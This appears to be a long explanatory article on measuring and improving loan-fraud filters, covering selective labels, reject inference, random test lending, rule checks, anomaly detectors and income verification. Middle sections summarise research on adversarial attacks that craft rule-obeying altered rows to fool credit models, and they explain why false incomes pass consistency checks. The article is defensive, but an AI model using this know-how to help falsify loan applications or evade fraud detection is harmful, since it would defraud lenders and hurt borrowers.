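Suppose the model would approve 14,000 applications a year, and the lender adds a filter that flags 2,000 of them as possibly altered. The lender refuses those and funds the other 12,000, and 4% of the funded loans default. It wants to know the filter's precision, the share of its alarms that are right. An alarm could be right because the applicant lied or because the applicant would have defaulted. The lender can check facts in the application to look for lies, but it can't observe whether the refused applicants would have defaulted because it never made those loans.

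| | Defaults on the 12,000 funded loans | Defaults the 2,000 flagged applicants would have caused | Flagged applicants who would have repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged applicants lied | 480 | 240 | 1,760 |
| All flagged applicants were honest | 480 | 80 | 1,920 |

The lender's records show 480 defaults in both cases. They look the same whether the filter catches only liars or only honest people.

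A sensible first test of a new filter is to run it on loans the lender made before it had one, because the lender knows how those ended. But those loans are at least two years old, and applicants may have changed how they lie. Once the filter has been in use for a few years, the recent records contain no funded loans of the kind it flags. If it wrongly flags everyone paid through a certain payroll company, none of them will get a loan, so no repayments will reveal the mistake. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system people want to improve.

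The credit model has the same problem. It estimates a 12% default risk for applicants earning 38,000, but a lender that refuses everyone above 8% can't learn from new loans whether that estimate is still correct.

### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

Lenders have long tried to fill in the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. One common version, augmentation, gives extra weight to some approved applicants so that together they resemble everyone who applied. According to *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), this assumes that two applicants with the same data *X* are equally likely to default, whether or not the lender accepted them. Statisticians call such labels missing at random, and write P(*A* | *X*, *Y\**) = P(*A* | *X*). The assumption fails if a loan officer refuses people because of something that isn't in the data,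 such as a court judgment.

Researchers can rarely check these methods, because they don't have the refused applicants' outcomes either. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used an unusual data set from Monedo, a company that made small consumer loans in Spain. Of 59,593 applications, Monedo had accepted 39,579 in the ordinary way, rejected 18,047, and approved the remaining 1,967 at random, including people it would normally have turned down. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was delinquent for at least three months in a row. By that measure, 39% of the ordinary accepted loans went bad, compared with 66% of the randomly approved ones.

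The researchers trained models on the accepted loans, with various corrections for the missing outcomes, and tested them on the random ones. In the table, AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. The last column shows the bad rate among the applicants each model would accept, averaged over acceptance rates between 20% and 40%.

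| Method | What it does about refused applicants | AUC | Bad rate among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | Learns from accepted loans only | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all as bad | Assumes that every one would default | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Two-step Heckman model | Models the lender's decision as well as the outcome | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | Gives more weight to accepted applicants who are typical of everyone who applies | 0.804 | 23.5% |
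| Parceling | Assigns good and bad labels by score band, at assumed default rates | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | Labels only selected applicants about whom a simple model is confident | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labelling every refused applicant as bad did far more harm than ignoring them. A lender does much the same when it records every flagged application as a fraud it prevented and trains the next filter on those records. The best method, the researchers' own, improved the bad rate by less than two percentage points, and they conclude that reject inference has "modest potential".

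Better testing made a bigger difference. When the researchers judged a model on accepted loans alone, their estimate of its AUC was typically off by 0.12. They then added the refused applicants, drew a random label for each from the probability implied by a credit score, and averaged the results over many draws, which reduced the error to 0.01. They could measure the improvement only because they had the random loans.

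The study also allows a rough estimate of how many of the people Monedo refused would have repaid. The researchers put Monedo's historical acceptance rate at 20–40%. If 66% of all applicants and 39% of accepted ones were bad risks, then between 73% and 84% of the refused ones were, so perhaps one in five would have repaid. The data set can't have the real proportions, because it contains more than twice as many accepted applications as rejected ones, which would require a bad rate of 125% among the rejected.

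Some lenders and researchers check refusals by scoring the rejected applicants with the existing model. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit for small Malaysian businesses, did this and none of the applicants scored as low-risk. The study concludes that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk. But the model's training data included no outcomes for rejected applicants, so the result shows only that its scores match the decisions people had already made.

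Reject inference is particularly unsuitable for judging a filter meant to catch lies. Suppose the filter flagged the liar who states 52,000 because of an oddity in the payslip file. A method that uses only the application data will compare the liar with approved applicants on 52,000 and assign a 4% chance of default. It will do this for every liar the filter caught, so the filter will seem to have refused good customers. Adding the payslip oddity to the data doesn't help, because the lender refused everyone who had it, leaving no approved applicants for comparison. More generally, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail with selective labels even when the data leave nothing out.

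Some other methods allow for facts outside the data, but they need a shadow variable, which is a fact that predicts repayment but played no part in the bank's decision. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) re-examines a 2013 study that Bücker co-wrote about a German bank. The bank had received 9,780 credit applications and accepted 4,000, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The 2013 study used the number of months at the current address as its shadow variable. Bücker found that this barely predicted repayment, scoring 0.33 on a test where the usual minimum is 10, so the data could hardly show how selective the bank had been. Among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, the odds of acceptance might have been 1.6 times or 630,000 times as high for good risks as for bad ones.

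None of the bank's 13 recorded characteristics would have worked, and neither would any of the six that Bücker examined in 1.8 million Lending Club applications. This is to be expected, because a lender looks for facts that predict default and uses them to decide, so any fact that predicts default well has probably influenced the decision.

### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

Whether an application gets through can also depend on who happens to review it. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this in a method called contraction. Suppose two loan officers each review 1,000 flagged applications, assigned at random. The lenient officer funds 400, of which 32 default, and the strict one funds 200, of which 12 default. The lender wants to know whether a new model would choose better than the strict officer:

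1. Take the 400 loans that the lenient officer funded.
2. Remove the 200 that the model considers riskiest.
3. Count the defaults among the 200 that remain, and compare them with the strict officer's 12.

Every loan in this comparison has an outcome, so the lender doesn't have to guess any. The method works even if the officers noticed things that aren't in the records. But the lender can't use it to evaluate a model that would approve people whom even the lenient officer refused.

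*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) makes similar comparisons for bail, using records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City. Which judge heard a case depended on who was working that day. Stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient fifth did, and reduced failures to appear in court by 18.7%. If they had started with the defendants the algorithm ranked as riskiest, they would have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 6.3 percentage points more.

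A lender might also want the default rate among all flagged applicants, including those whom both officers refused. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the choice of officer as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. With two officers, their formula divides the difference in defaults by the difference in approvals:

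(3.2% − 1.2%) / (40% − 20%) = 10%.

The lenient officer's extra 200 loans brought 20 extra defaults, and the formula applies that 10% rate to everyone flagged. The rate is correct if, for example, the unrecorded facts that influence the officers are unrelated to repayment. But officers presumably use those facts because they think they help predict repayment. If both officers fund the safest-looking people first, the people they both refuse are riskier than the extra 200, and 10% is too low.

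Chen and colleagues consider such assumptions often implausible and also calculate bounds, which require much weaker ones. At least 3.2% of the lenient officer's 1,000 applicants would default if funded, because 32 already have. If all 600 refused applicants would have defaulted too, the rate would be 63.2%. The true rate for flagged applicants is therefore between 3.2% and 63.2%, leaving aside chance variation in who was assigned to each officer, and that range is too wide to be much use. Bounds are informative when at least one officer approves nearly everyone. If the lenient officer had funded 950 applicants and 90 had defaulted, the range would have been 9% to 14%.

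The bounds can still help train a model. Chen and colleagues took 10,459 home loans with known outcomes, simulated ten officers and hid the outcomes of the loans those officers would have refused. Models trained using the bounds did better than those trained using the exact formula, even when the formula's assumption held, perhaps because the formula divides one small difference by another, which gives unstable results.

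An automatic filter applies the same rule to every applicant, so the lender cannot learn from loans that a more lenient officer approved. The lender has to vary the decisions itself.

### Lending to a few suspects at random

Suppose the lender funds a random 5% of the 2,000 applications it flags each year, on the same terms as other loans. That gives 100 loans, each representing 20 flagged applications. After 24 months, the lender counts the defaults. The intervals below use Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion.

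| Defaults among the 100 loans | 95% interval for the default rate of all flagged applicants | Flagged applicants, out of 2,000, who would have repaid |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7% to 20% | 1,600 to 1,860 |
| 8 | 4% to 15% | 1,700 to 1,920 |
| 4 | 2% to 10% | 1,800 to 1,970 |

The lender can now roughly estimate how many good borrowers its filter turns away, which its ordinary records could never show. Twelve defaults would rule out the 4% rate expected if all the flagged applicants were honest, and four would rule out the 12% expected if they were all lying. But the intervals for these two results overlap between 7% and 10%, a range that includes the lender's 8% cut-off, so neither result would settle whether flagged applicants are, on average, too risky to lend to.

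More loans would narrow the interval. If the lender continued for four years and 48 of 400 borrowers defaulted, the interval would be 9% to 16%. With 16 defaults, it would be 2% to 6%. Neither interval includes the cut-off, but the lender would have to wait six years for the last outcomes. It could instead fund 20% of flagged applications for one year.

These results measure risk. The lender could find out how many flagged applicants lied by checking the stated incomes of a random sample of them. This takes days and doesn't require lending anyone money.

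*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) relates this kind of decision to bandit problems, in which a gambler learns only what the chosen slot machine pays. The gambler has to spend some money on machines that look bad in case one of them isn't. Unlike slot machines, though, applicants may respond to what the lender does. If each application gets a new 5% chance of being picked at random, someone who applies 20 times has a 64% chance of being picked at least once. The lender should therefore make one draw per person, keep the result, and not publish the odds.

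### The price of the experiment and who pays it

Suppose each default costs the lender 6,000 and the lender breaks even at an 8% default rate. It must then earn about 520 on each repaid loan. At a 12% default rate it loses about 260 per loan on average, and at 4% it gains about 260. So if every flagged applicant lied as in the example, the lender loses about 26,000 on the 100 random loans. If every alarm is false, it gains about 26,000 and discovers that its filter has been costing it 520,000 a year in lost business.

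This favours the experiment, but it depends on liars defaulting only 12% of the time. People who use stolen identities may never pay anything, and the theft also harms the victim. The lender can reasonably leave such cases out of the experiment, but then it won't learn how often it wrongly suspects a stolen identity. Monedo's loans show what random lending can cost when the applicants are risky. Kozodoi and colleagues don't report what these loans cost, but their profit estimates assume an average loan of $375, interest of 17.33% and a loss of half the amount owed on default. On those figures, 1,967 loans with a 66% bad rate would lose about $158,000, or $80 per loan.

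It is harder to put a monetary value on fairness. A random draw treats flagged applicants equally and gives some honest people a loan that the filter would have denied them. But it also gives a 5% chance of a loan to someone who earns 38,000 and lies about it, while someone who truthfully states 38,000 has no chance. The lender could correct this by including applicants who were refused after telling the truth in the draw, which would also let it check the model's 12% estimate.

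Experimenting with random lending can also hurt borrowers. Someone who gets a loan they can't afford may end up with debt collectors and a damaged credit record. In many countries, lenders also have a legal duty to check that borrowers can afford their loans, which may rule out random lending to people they have good reason to think can't. Smaller loans would reduce the harm, but they are easier to repay, so their outcomes wouldn't show what would have happened with the original loans.

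### When the decision changes the outcome

A lender's decision can affect whether the borrower defaults, for example through the size of the loan. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls these intervention effects and treats them as a separate problem from selective labels, where the outcome is missing. With intervention effects, the lender sees an outcome, but only the one that followed from its own decision.

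Suppose the lender stops refusing flagged applicants and charges them 25% interest instead of 9%. On a three-year loan of 10,000, the monthly payment rises from 318 to 398. Assume all the flagged applicants are honest, and the extra 80 a month raises their default rate from 4% to 7%. The lender will see that flagged borrowers default almost twice as often as others and may conclude that the filter works, even though the higher payments caused the whole difference. Computer scientists call a prediction performative if acting on it changes what it predicts.

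The opposite can also happen. If staff phone flagged borrowers before each payment is due, fewer of them may default, and a filter that correctly identified risky people will seem to have raised false alarms.

The lender can separate the filter's accuracy from the effect of the price by charging a random half of flagged borrowers the ordinary 9%. In the example, that half would default at 4%, the same rate as everyone else, which would show that the flag itself predicted nothing. The lender should count everyone it made an offer to, including those who said no, because applicants with better offers elsewhere will tend to turn down a loan at 25%, so those who accept may be riskier from the start. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a similar second step in bail, where the judge sets an amount and the defendant then either pays it or doesn't.

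Decisions also affect who applies later and what they write. Valdrighi and colleagues model this as a chain in which today's decision changes a person's future data, which in turn change their future ability to repay. An honest applicant who is refused may miss the chance to build a credit record and look worse next year. A liar who is refused after claiming 52,000 may claim 49,000 next time. This year's random loans show only how risky this year's flagged applicants are, so the lender has to keep making a few random loans for as long as it uses the filter.

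## Checking whether the row is possible and plausible

A lender that funds a few suspicious applications at random must wait 24 months to learn how risky they were, but on the day of the decision it can check whether an application describes somebody who could exist. For example, an applicant with 12 open credit accounts can't have only 10 accounts in total. Researchers call a rule like this, which every real row must obey, a domain constraint. A lender can also look for rows that break no rule but are unlike earlier applications. In tests on credit data, checking the rules has stopped nearly every altered row made by methods that ignore them. Neither check stops a false value that is plausible, such as a made-up income of 52,000.

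### Four kinds of rule

In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) worked out the rules for a version of the Lending Club data with 1.22 million finished loans and 47 fields. They found 94 limits (a minimum and a maximum for each field), 19 fields that an applicant can't change, and 10 relations between fields. The table sorts such rules by kind. The examples of the term and the accounts come from *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), which uses the same data.

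| Kind of rule | Example from the Lending Club data | Does stating 52,000 instead of 38,000 break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed field | Applicants can't change the fields that Lending Club controls | No, the applicant supplies the income |
| Range or type | The term is 36 or 60 months, and every field lies between the lowest and highest values in the training loans | No, 52,000 is an ordinary income |
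| Arithmetic link | The instalment follows from the amount, the interest rate and the term | No, the formula doesn't include income |
| Other link between fields | Open accounts don't exceed total accounts | No, the accounts stay the same |

The arithmetic link is the usual formula for a loan with equal payments:

*I* = *L* · *R*(1 + *R*)<sup>*T*</sup> / ((1 + *R*)<sup>*T*</sup> − 1),

where *I* is the monthly instalment, *L* the amount, *R* the monthly interest rate and *T* the number of months. A loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 9% a year has an instalment of 318. If a program changes the amount to 9,500 and leaves the instalment at 318, no such loan can exist, because the instalment would have to be 302.

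A lender can test most of these rules on a single row. But the row doesn't show whether anyone has changed the fixed fields, so the lender protects those by filling them in from its own records.

Software can also measure how badly a row breaks the rules. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* gives each rule a penalty, which is zero if the row obeys the rule and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. For the rules about the term and the accounts, the total is

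penalty = min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open accounts − total accounts).

An application for a 40-month loan from someone with 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total would score 4 + 2 = 6. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) writes all rules in one general form, *g*(*x*) ≤ *b*, and defines an attack as the smallest change to a row that makes the model wrong while still satisfying every rule. The accounts rule fits this form if *g* is open accounts minus total accounts and *b* is zero.

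### Who writes the rules

People who know the data write most of these rules. In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020) drew up rules for a system at BGL BNP Paribas that decides whether customers may overdraw their accounts. They couldn't publish the real fields but gave comparable examples. A customer's debt ratio must equal monthly loan repayments divided by monthly income, and the bank's own risk rating must be a whole number from 1 to 10. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a public benchmark of attacks on tabular models, lets users write such rules in a readable form instead of code.

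Choosing the rules takes some judgement, and nobody can be sure that the list is complete. *TabularBench* gives the number of relations in the Lending Club data as 9 in one place and 10 in another. Rules can also contradict each other, for example when a limit on one field excludes a value that a formula requires.

Software can learn rules from old rows instead. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes earlier work that did this with Valiant's algorithm, which starts with a long list of candidate rules and deletes every rule that at least one real row breaks. The remaining rules fit all the old rows, but some may do so only by coincidence. If no borrower under 25 in those rows has a mortgage, the algorithm may keep a rule that nobody under 25 can have one, and the check will then wrongly flag the first honest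 applicant who does.

The limits in the Lending Club data have the same weakness, because they are the most extreme values among the training loans. If honest applicants are random draws from one population, the chance that a new applicant falls outside the range of *n* earlier ones on a given numerical field is at most 2/(*n* + 1). With 20 fields and the 915,000 training loans that Simonetto and colleagues used, at most about 1 honest applicant in 23,000 would break a limit. A small lender with 2,000 old loans could wrongly stop up to 1 honest applicant in 50. Rising wages would make the problem worse, since each year's highest earners would exceed the old maximum. A lender can safely reject an impossible instalment, but someone should check an income above the old maximum before refusing the loan.

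### What rule checks stop

Ghamizi and colleagues tested three existing attacks, none of which took the rules into account, on the bank's overdraft system. The system was a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) that had processed more than 400,000 requests. The attacks changed its decision in 17%, 75% and 80% of cases, but every altered row broke at least one rule, so checking the bank's rules would have stopped them all.

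The researchers then built a search for rows that changed the system's decision, differed little from the original request, secured a large overdraft and satisfied the rules. The search could change only 16 of the 46 fields, and it started from 4,000 requests that the system had correctly refused. For 17.2% of them, it found a row that satisfied every rule and got the overdraft approved. For 8.45%, the approved overdraft was also above 1,000 currency units, the minimum the researchers considered worth an attacker's effort.

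Simonetto and colleagues did similar experiments on 4,000 Lending Club loans that borrowers had failed to repay.

| System | Decisions changed by attacks that ignore the rules | The same, counting only rows that obey the rules | Valid changes by an attack that follows the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank overdrafts, random forest | 17–80% | 0% | 17.2% |
| Lending Club, neural network | 22% | 0% | 97.5% |
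| Lending Club, random forest | 12% | 0% | 41.5% |

The last column shows that the rules produced the zeros in the middle column only because those attacks did not account for them. On the neural network, an attack that followed the rules nearly always found a valid row that changed the decision.

This attack also had to keep its changes small. The researchers rescaled every field to run from 0 to 1 and limited the total distance from the original row to 0.2. If incomes in the training data ranged from 0 to a million, raising a stated income from 38,000 to 52,000 would count as a change of only 0.014.

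The results for newer neural networks are similar. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* tested five of them on Lending Club loans that had gone bad. Before the attack, each identified between 66% and 70% of these loans. Afterwards, four identified between 0% and 8%, and the fifth identified 54%. The researchers counted any row that broke a rule as caught, so these failures all come from valid rows. Halving the permitted size of the changes helped only some models. One rose from 8% to 24%, while another stayed at 0%.

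They also tried LowProFool, the attack by Ballet and colleagues, which had changed 94% of decisions on Lending Club data in its original test. In their test, it reduced the models' accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. The two tests used different models and settings, but the attack probably did worse partly because the altered rows now had to obey the rules.

More rules don't necessarily give more protection. Another data set in the study, on malicious network traffic, has 360 rules, but the attack still reduced one model's accuracy from 96% to 0%. It had no effect on two of the other four models.

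The rules also matter when a lender chooses between models. *TabularBench* compared more than 200 models on five data sets, assuming that the system quarantines and refuses any row that breaks a rule. Among models with ordinary training, resistance to attacks that ignore the rules was unrelated to resistance to attacks that follow them. A lender that tested its models only with the first kind could easily pick one that fails against the second. (Retraining on valid altered rows made some models much harder to fool.)

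All these success rates assume that an altered row keeps the label of the original loan, as Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) state in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*. Checking the rules doesn't test this assumption, because it shows only that the altered row could belong to some borrower, not whether that borrower would repay.

### Why a false form usually obeys the rules

In these experiments, a program edits the finished row, whereas a real applicant fills in a form and the lender's software turns the answers into a row. Simonetto and colleagues note that any row made from a real object satisfies the rules by construction. A form with a false income is a real object in this sense, so the software will turn it into a row that satisfies the rules.

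Suppose the applicant in the running example pays 760 a month on existing debts, or 9,120 a year. On the true income of 38,000, the ratio of debt to income is 24%. If the applicant states 52,000, the lender's software divides 9,120 by 52,000 and enters 17.5%. The income and the ratio are consistent, and the lie has improved both. An attack program that edited only the income would have left the ratio at 24%, and the mismatch would have revealed the edit.

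A lender can therefore expose a false application by comparing related fields only if the fields come from separate answers or sources. For example, the lender could ask for annual salary on one page and for hourly wage and weekly hours on another. This would catch careless liars, but an applicant who does the arithmetic can make the answers agree.

Simonetto and colleagues also tried adding artificial rules as a defence. They paired important fields and gave each pair a new field that is 1 if exactly one of the two is at or above its average, and 0 otherwise. An attack that changes either of the original fields may then have to change the new one to match. This lowered the success rate of their best attack from 97.5% to 80.4% on the neural network, and from 41.5% to 19.7% on the random forest, even though the attacker knew about the extra rules. The defence makes a computer's search harder,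 but it would do nothing against a lie on a form, because the lender's software would calculate the new field from the false income.

Rule checks are more useful against someone who can edit the data directly. Ghamizi and colleagues considered such an attacker for the overdraft system, a third party who could modify customers' profiles as well as the amounts requested. A dishonest broker who uploads applications as data files, including the calculated fields, would have similar access. The checks also catch typing errors, which are probably far more common than attacks.

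*TabularBench* points out that outsiders often don't know which fields the lender calculates internally or how the fields are related. This makes it hard to construct a valid row from scratch. But an applicant who overstates their income doesn't need to know any of this, because the lender calculates the internal fields itself.

### Rows that look unlike the others

A row can satisfy every rule and still be strange. A 19-year-old with an income of 400,000 and no bank account is possible, but a lender would want to know more. Anomaly detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, compares each new row with a collection of ordinary rows to find cases like this.

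*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) uses two standard detectors of unusual rows. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random points and counts how many splits it takes to separate a row from all the others. Unusual rows need only a few. An autoencoder is a neural network trained on ordinary rows to compress a row and then reconstruct it, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the row is unusual.

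Their main idea is to compare a row only with others that have the outcome the model predicts for it. An altered row usually resembles its original. It may look ordinary among all applications, because plenty of risky people apply for loans. If the model predicts that the applicant will repay, the row should also look ordinary among borrowers who repaid, but an altered row may stand out. For a lender, this means training one detector on repaid loans and another on defaults, then using the one that matches the model's prediction.

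A second test checks how the model reached its prediction, using SHAP, a method that assigns each field a positive or negative contribution to the prediction. For each outcome, the researchers record each field's lowest and highest contribution among ordinary rows. They flag a new row if any field's contribution falls outside that range. This could catch an applicant who invents pets to get a loan, if pets had never counted so heavily in an honest applicant's favour. It wouldn't catch the false income, since an income of 52,000 has helped many honest applicants in the same way.

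The paper opens with the example of an applicant who slightly overstates their income to get a loan, but its experiments concern hateful Twitter users, intensive care patients and the quality of video transmissions, so they can't show how often the detectors would catch a lie on a loan application. The benchmark by He and colleagues doesn't show this either. It counts any wrong answer from the model as a successful attack, including one that makes a safe borrower look risky, which no applicant wants. Its definition of an attack also doesn't require the altered row to obey rules that link fields.

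Itzhakev and colleagues also describe a way to make altered rows more coherent. If some fields depend on others in ways nobody can write down exactly, a regression model can learn the relationship from ordinary rows and fill in matching values. A lender could use the same kind of model to check applications by predicting each applicant's income from the other fields and looking for large differences from the stated income.

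In the running example, suppose that people with the applicant's job, age and district earn 41,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 12,000 and a roughly normal distribution. The stated 52,000 is 0.9 standard deviations above the average, and about 18% of honest people with the same details earn at least that much. If the lender flags incomes more than two standard deviations above the average, its limit is 65,000, so the lie passes, and so does the true income of 38,000. To catch the lie, the lender would have to lower its limit to 52,000 and question nearly one in five honest people in this group, including the applicant who really got a raise. Applicants could still avoid being flagged by claiming 50,000.

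### Honest applicants who look odd

Every detector needs a threshold, which determines how many honest people it stops. Itzhakev and colleagues flag a row if the autoencoder's error is more than two standard deviations above the average error for its class. If the errors follow a normal curve, this flags about 2.3% of ordinary rows. For other distributions, the share can be as high as 20%.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and 10 of them state a false income. With a 2.3% false-alarm rate, the detector flags about 23 of the 990 honest applications. If it also flags half of the false ones, 5 of its 28 alarms, or 18%, are correct. But if the false applications look no more unusual than the honest ones, it flags them at the same 2.3% rate. Only 1% of its alarms are then correct, which is no better than picking applications at random.

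The false alarms won't be spread evenly. A detector flags rows that resemble few earlier rows, so it will tend to flag honest people from small groups. If 2% of honest applicants are recent immigrants with good salaries and no local credit history, a detector could flag 30% of them and 1.7% of everyone else and still have an overall false alarm rate of about 2.3%. The immigrants would then make up about a quarter of the honest people it flags. Someone with two jobs, or a career changer whose income doesn't match their years of experience, could be flagged wrongly for the same reason.

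A lender's own history can make this worse, because a detector trained on repaid loans has few examples of the kinds of people the lender used to refuse. If the lender has rarely lent to the self-employed, a self-employed applicant who would repay may look suspicious only because the data includes few people like them.

Experiments can easily understate the problem. Itzhakev and colleagues removed outliers and rows with more than 80% of their values missing before they began. This is common practice and made their comparison of attacks cleaner, but it removed many of the unusual honest cases that would have been hardest for the detectors. A lender can't remove its unusual applicants, so before using a detector, it should test the detector on old applications whose facts it has already confirmed, and compare false alarm rates between groups as well as overall.

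The harm also depends on how the lender responds to an alarm. Asking for a payslip delays an honest newcomer by a few days, but refusing the application denies them the loan, and the lender never finds out that they would have repaid it.

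## Confirming the facts at their source

A stated income of 52,000 breaks no rule and looks ordinary, so the lender has to check it with someone other than the applicant. This is called source verification, and it means confirming a field with an employer, a bank, a tax office or anyone else who holds an independent record. The applicant's income is already set on decision day, so the lender can confirm it in minutes or days instead of 24 months. The lender still won't know whether the applicant will repay, but it can run its model on accurate data.

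### Who supplies each field

In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020), Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik study how an agency can discourage lies when it can check only some applicants. They divide each person's data into "known" fields, which the agency gets from elsewhere, and "self-reported" fields. In loan applications, a payslip can be hard to classify because the employer issues it but the applicant usually passes it to the lender. If the applicant uploads it as a file, the lender should treat it as self-reported.

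| Field | Who supplies it | What it takes to fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Income, expenses and loan purpose on the form | Applicant | Typing |
| Payslip, bank statement or tax return, uploaded as a file | Applicant | Editing software |
| Salary payments in a direct feed from the bank | Bank | Real money passing through the account |
| Job and salary, confirmed by phone or from payroll records | Employer | An accomplice or a sham company |
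| Existing debts and missed payments | Credit bureau | Usually somebody else's identity |
| Taxable income | Tax office | Paying tax on income that doesn't exist |

An applicant can easily change the fields in the top two rows. The lender should start by confirming those that also strongly influence the model's decision, most obviously income. The method of Renard and colleagues, which lists the fields that a particular decision depended on, could help the lender choose.

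Before the financial crisis of 2008, many US lenders made "stated-income" loans without checking borrowers' incomes. According to National Mortgage News' *MARI*, one of these lenders later compared 100 such loans with tax records. Ninety of the borrowers had exaggerated their income by at least 5%, and almost 60 by more than 50%. In the running example, the applicant who claims 52,000 instead of 38,000 exaggerates by 37%. The lender's check was simple and didn't require waiting for anyone to default, though one lender's 100 loans aren't enough to tell how common lying was across the market.

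### Do borrowers who misstate facts default more often?

*Liar's Loan?* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014) studied all 721,767 mortgages that a large US bank funded between January 2004 and February 2008. The bank had asked some borrowers for full proof of their finances and others for little or none. Borrowers with little documentation were about 5 to 11 percentage points more likely to fall at least 60 days behind, depending on who had arranged the loan. On paper the two groups were equally good risks. Differences in the bank's records explained almost none of the gap, so a model that used only those records could not have accounted for it.

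Income even pointed in the wrong direction. Among fully documented borrowers, those with higher incomes fell behind less often. Among the others, those who *stated* higher incomes fell behind more often. To find out why, the researchers estimated how much each of these borrowers had exaggerated:

1. Using the fully documented loans, learn to predict income from the borrower's age, sex, race and credit score, the year, and the neighbourhood's average income and unemployment.
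2. Predict the income of each borrower who had provided little documentation.
3. Subtract the prediction from the stated income and treat the rest as a rough measure of exaggeration.

The researchers left out self-employed people, who may avoid documentation for other reasons. The average stated income was 28.7% above the prediction, and the median was 20% above it. Among loans arranged by independent brokers, a one-standard-deviation increase in the unexplained part of income was associated with a 4.0-point increase in delinquency. The increase was only 1.4 points when loans with similar terms were compared. Much of the difference came from loan size, because people who stated higher incomes could borrow more. A lie about income can therefore make default more likely both by hiding an existing risk and by getting the borrower a loan that is too big.

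The prediction explained only 6.9% of the variation in income, so the method can't identify individual liars. A borrower with a large unexplained income may simply earn more than most similar people. But when the researchers ran the same test on the fully documented loans, higher unexplained income went with slightly *less* delinquency, as it should if the extra income is real. This makes exaggeration a convincing explanation for the opposite result among the unverified loans.

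Garmaise (2015), in *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, looked for false statements about savings and other assets. If everyone reports honestly, about as many people should report assets just below a round number such as 100,000 as just above it. Garmaise found significantly more mortgage borrowers just above such thresholds than just below. Those just above were almost 25 percentage points more likely to become delinquent, in a sample with an average delinquency rate of 20%. Among borrowers with unverified assets, the difference was over 40 points. Adding such clues to a risk model helped it find delinquent loans, but it also misjudged some safe ones, since some borrowers really do have assets just above a threshold.

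Mian and Sufi (2015), in *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications during the Credit Expansion*, used US tax records, but for whole zip codes instead of individuals. For each of 3,014 zip codes, they calculated

overstatement = yearly growth in income on mortgage applications − yearly growth in income reported to the tax office,

for the period from 2002 to 2005. In Englewood and Garfield Park, two poor neighbourhoods in Chicago, incomes on applications grew 7.7% a year while taxed incomes grew 1.9%. In the rest of Chicago, the figures were 4.3% and 4.0%. Comparing zip codes within the same county, the researchers found that mortgage default rates later rose more where the gap had been larger. By their estimate, an extra 10 points of overstatement went with an extra rise of about 1.3 points in the default rate between 2005 and 2010.

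The gap could also arise because home buyers aren't a random sample of residents. The economists Adelino, Schoar and Severino argued that people with rising incomes were buying homes in poorer areas. Mian and Sufi reply that such areas should then have become richer, but in the zip codes with large gaps, incomes grew more slowly afterwards and poverty increased. The people who moved in also didn't have better credit scores than existing residents. Mian and Sufi's explanation fits this evidence better, but data on whole zip codes can't show which applications were false or who falsified them. Mian and Sufi note that brokers and lenders sometimes inflated incomes without the borrower's knowledge.

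### The Australian cases of 2026

In early 2026, newspapers reported that Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest home lender, suspected that customers had obtained about A$1 billion of home loans with false documents. Bloomberg's *Australia Signals Need to Act on Loan Fraud Seen at A$1 Billion* (Haigh, 2026) gave the same estimate. The bank's Australian home loans totalled about A$634 billion, according to UNSW's *Why Commonwealth Bank's $1 billion suspected loan fraud should change how we bank and do business* (2026), so the suspect loans were about 0.16% of the total.

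The bank discovered the problem through internal complaints and a review of documents, not through missed payments. Information Age's *AI heist*, citing the Australian Financial Review, reports that two whistleblowers complained in 2025 through SpeakUp, the bank's internal system for reporting fraud. They accused a mortgage broker and a lender in the bank's private banking division of forging income statements. An alleged fraud of about A$150 million against a rival, NAB, around the same time reportedly also led Commonwealth Bank to investigate its own loans. A review of its compliance practices and customers' documents then found many applications that looked doctored, some of them AI-generated, according to MPA's *Commonwealth Bank uncovers $1bn in suspected home loan fraud*. The bank reported the matter to the police and the corporate regulator. As of the Information Age report, neither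 the bank nor the authorities had publicly explained what part AI played.

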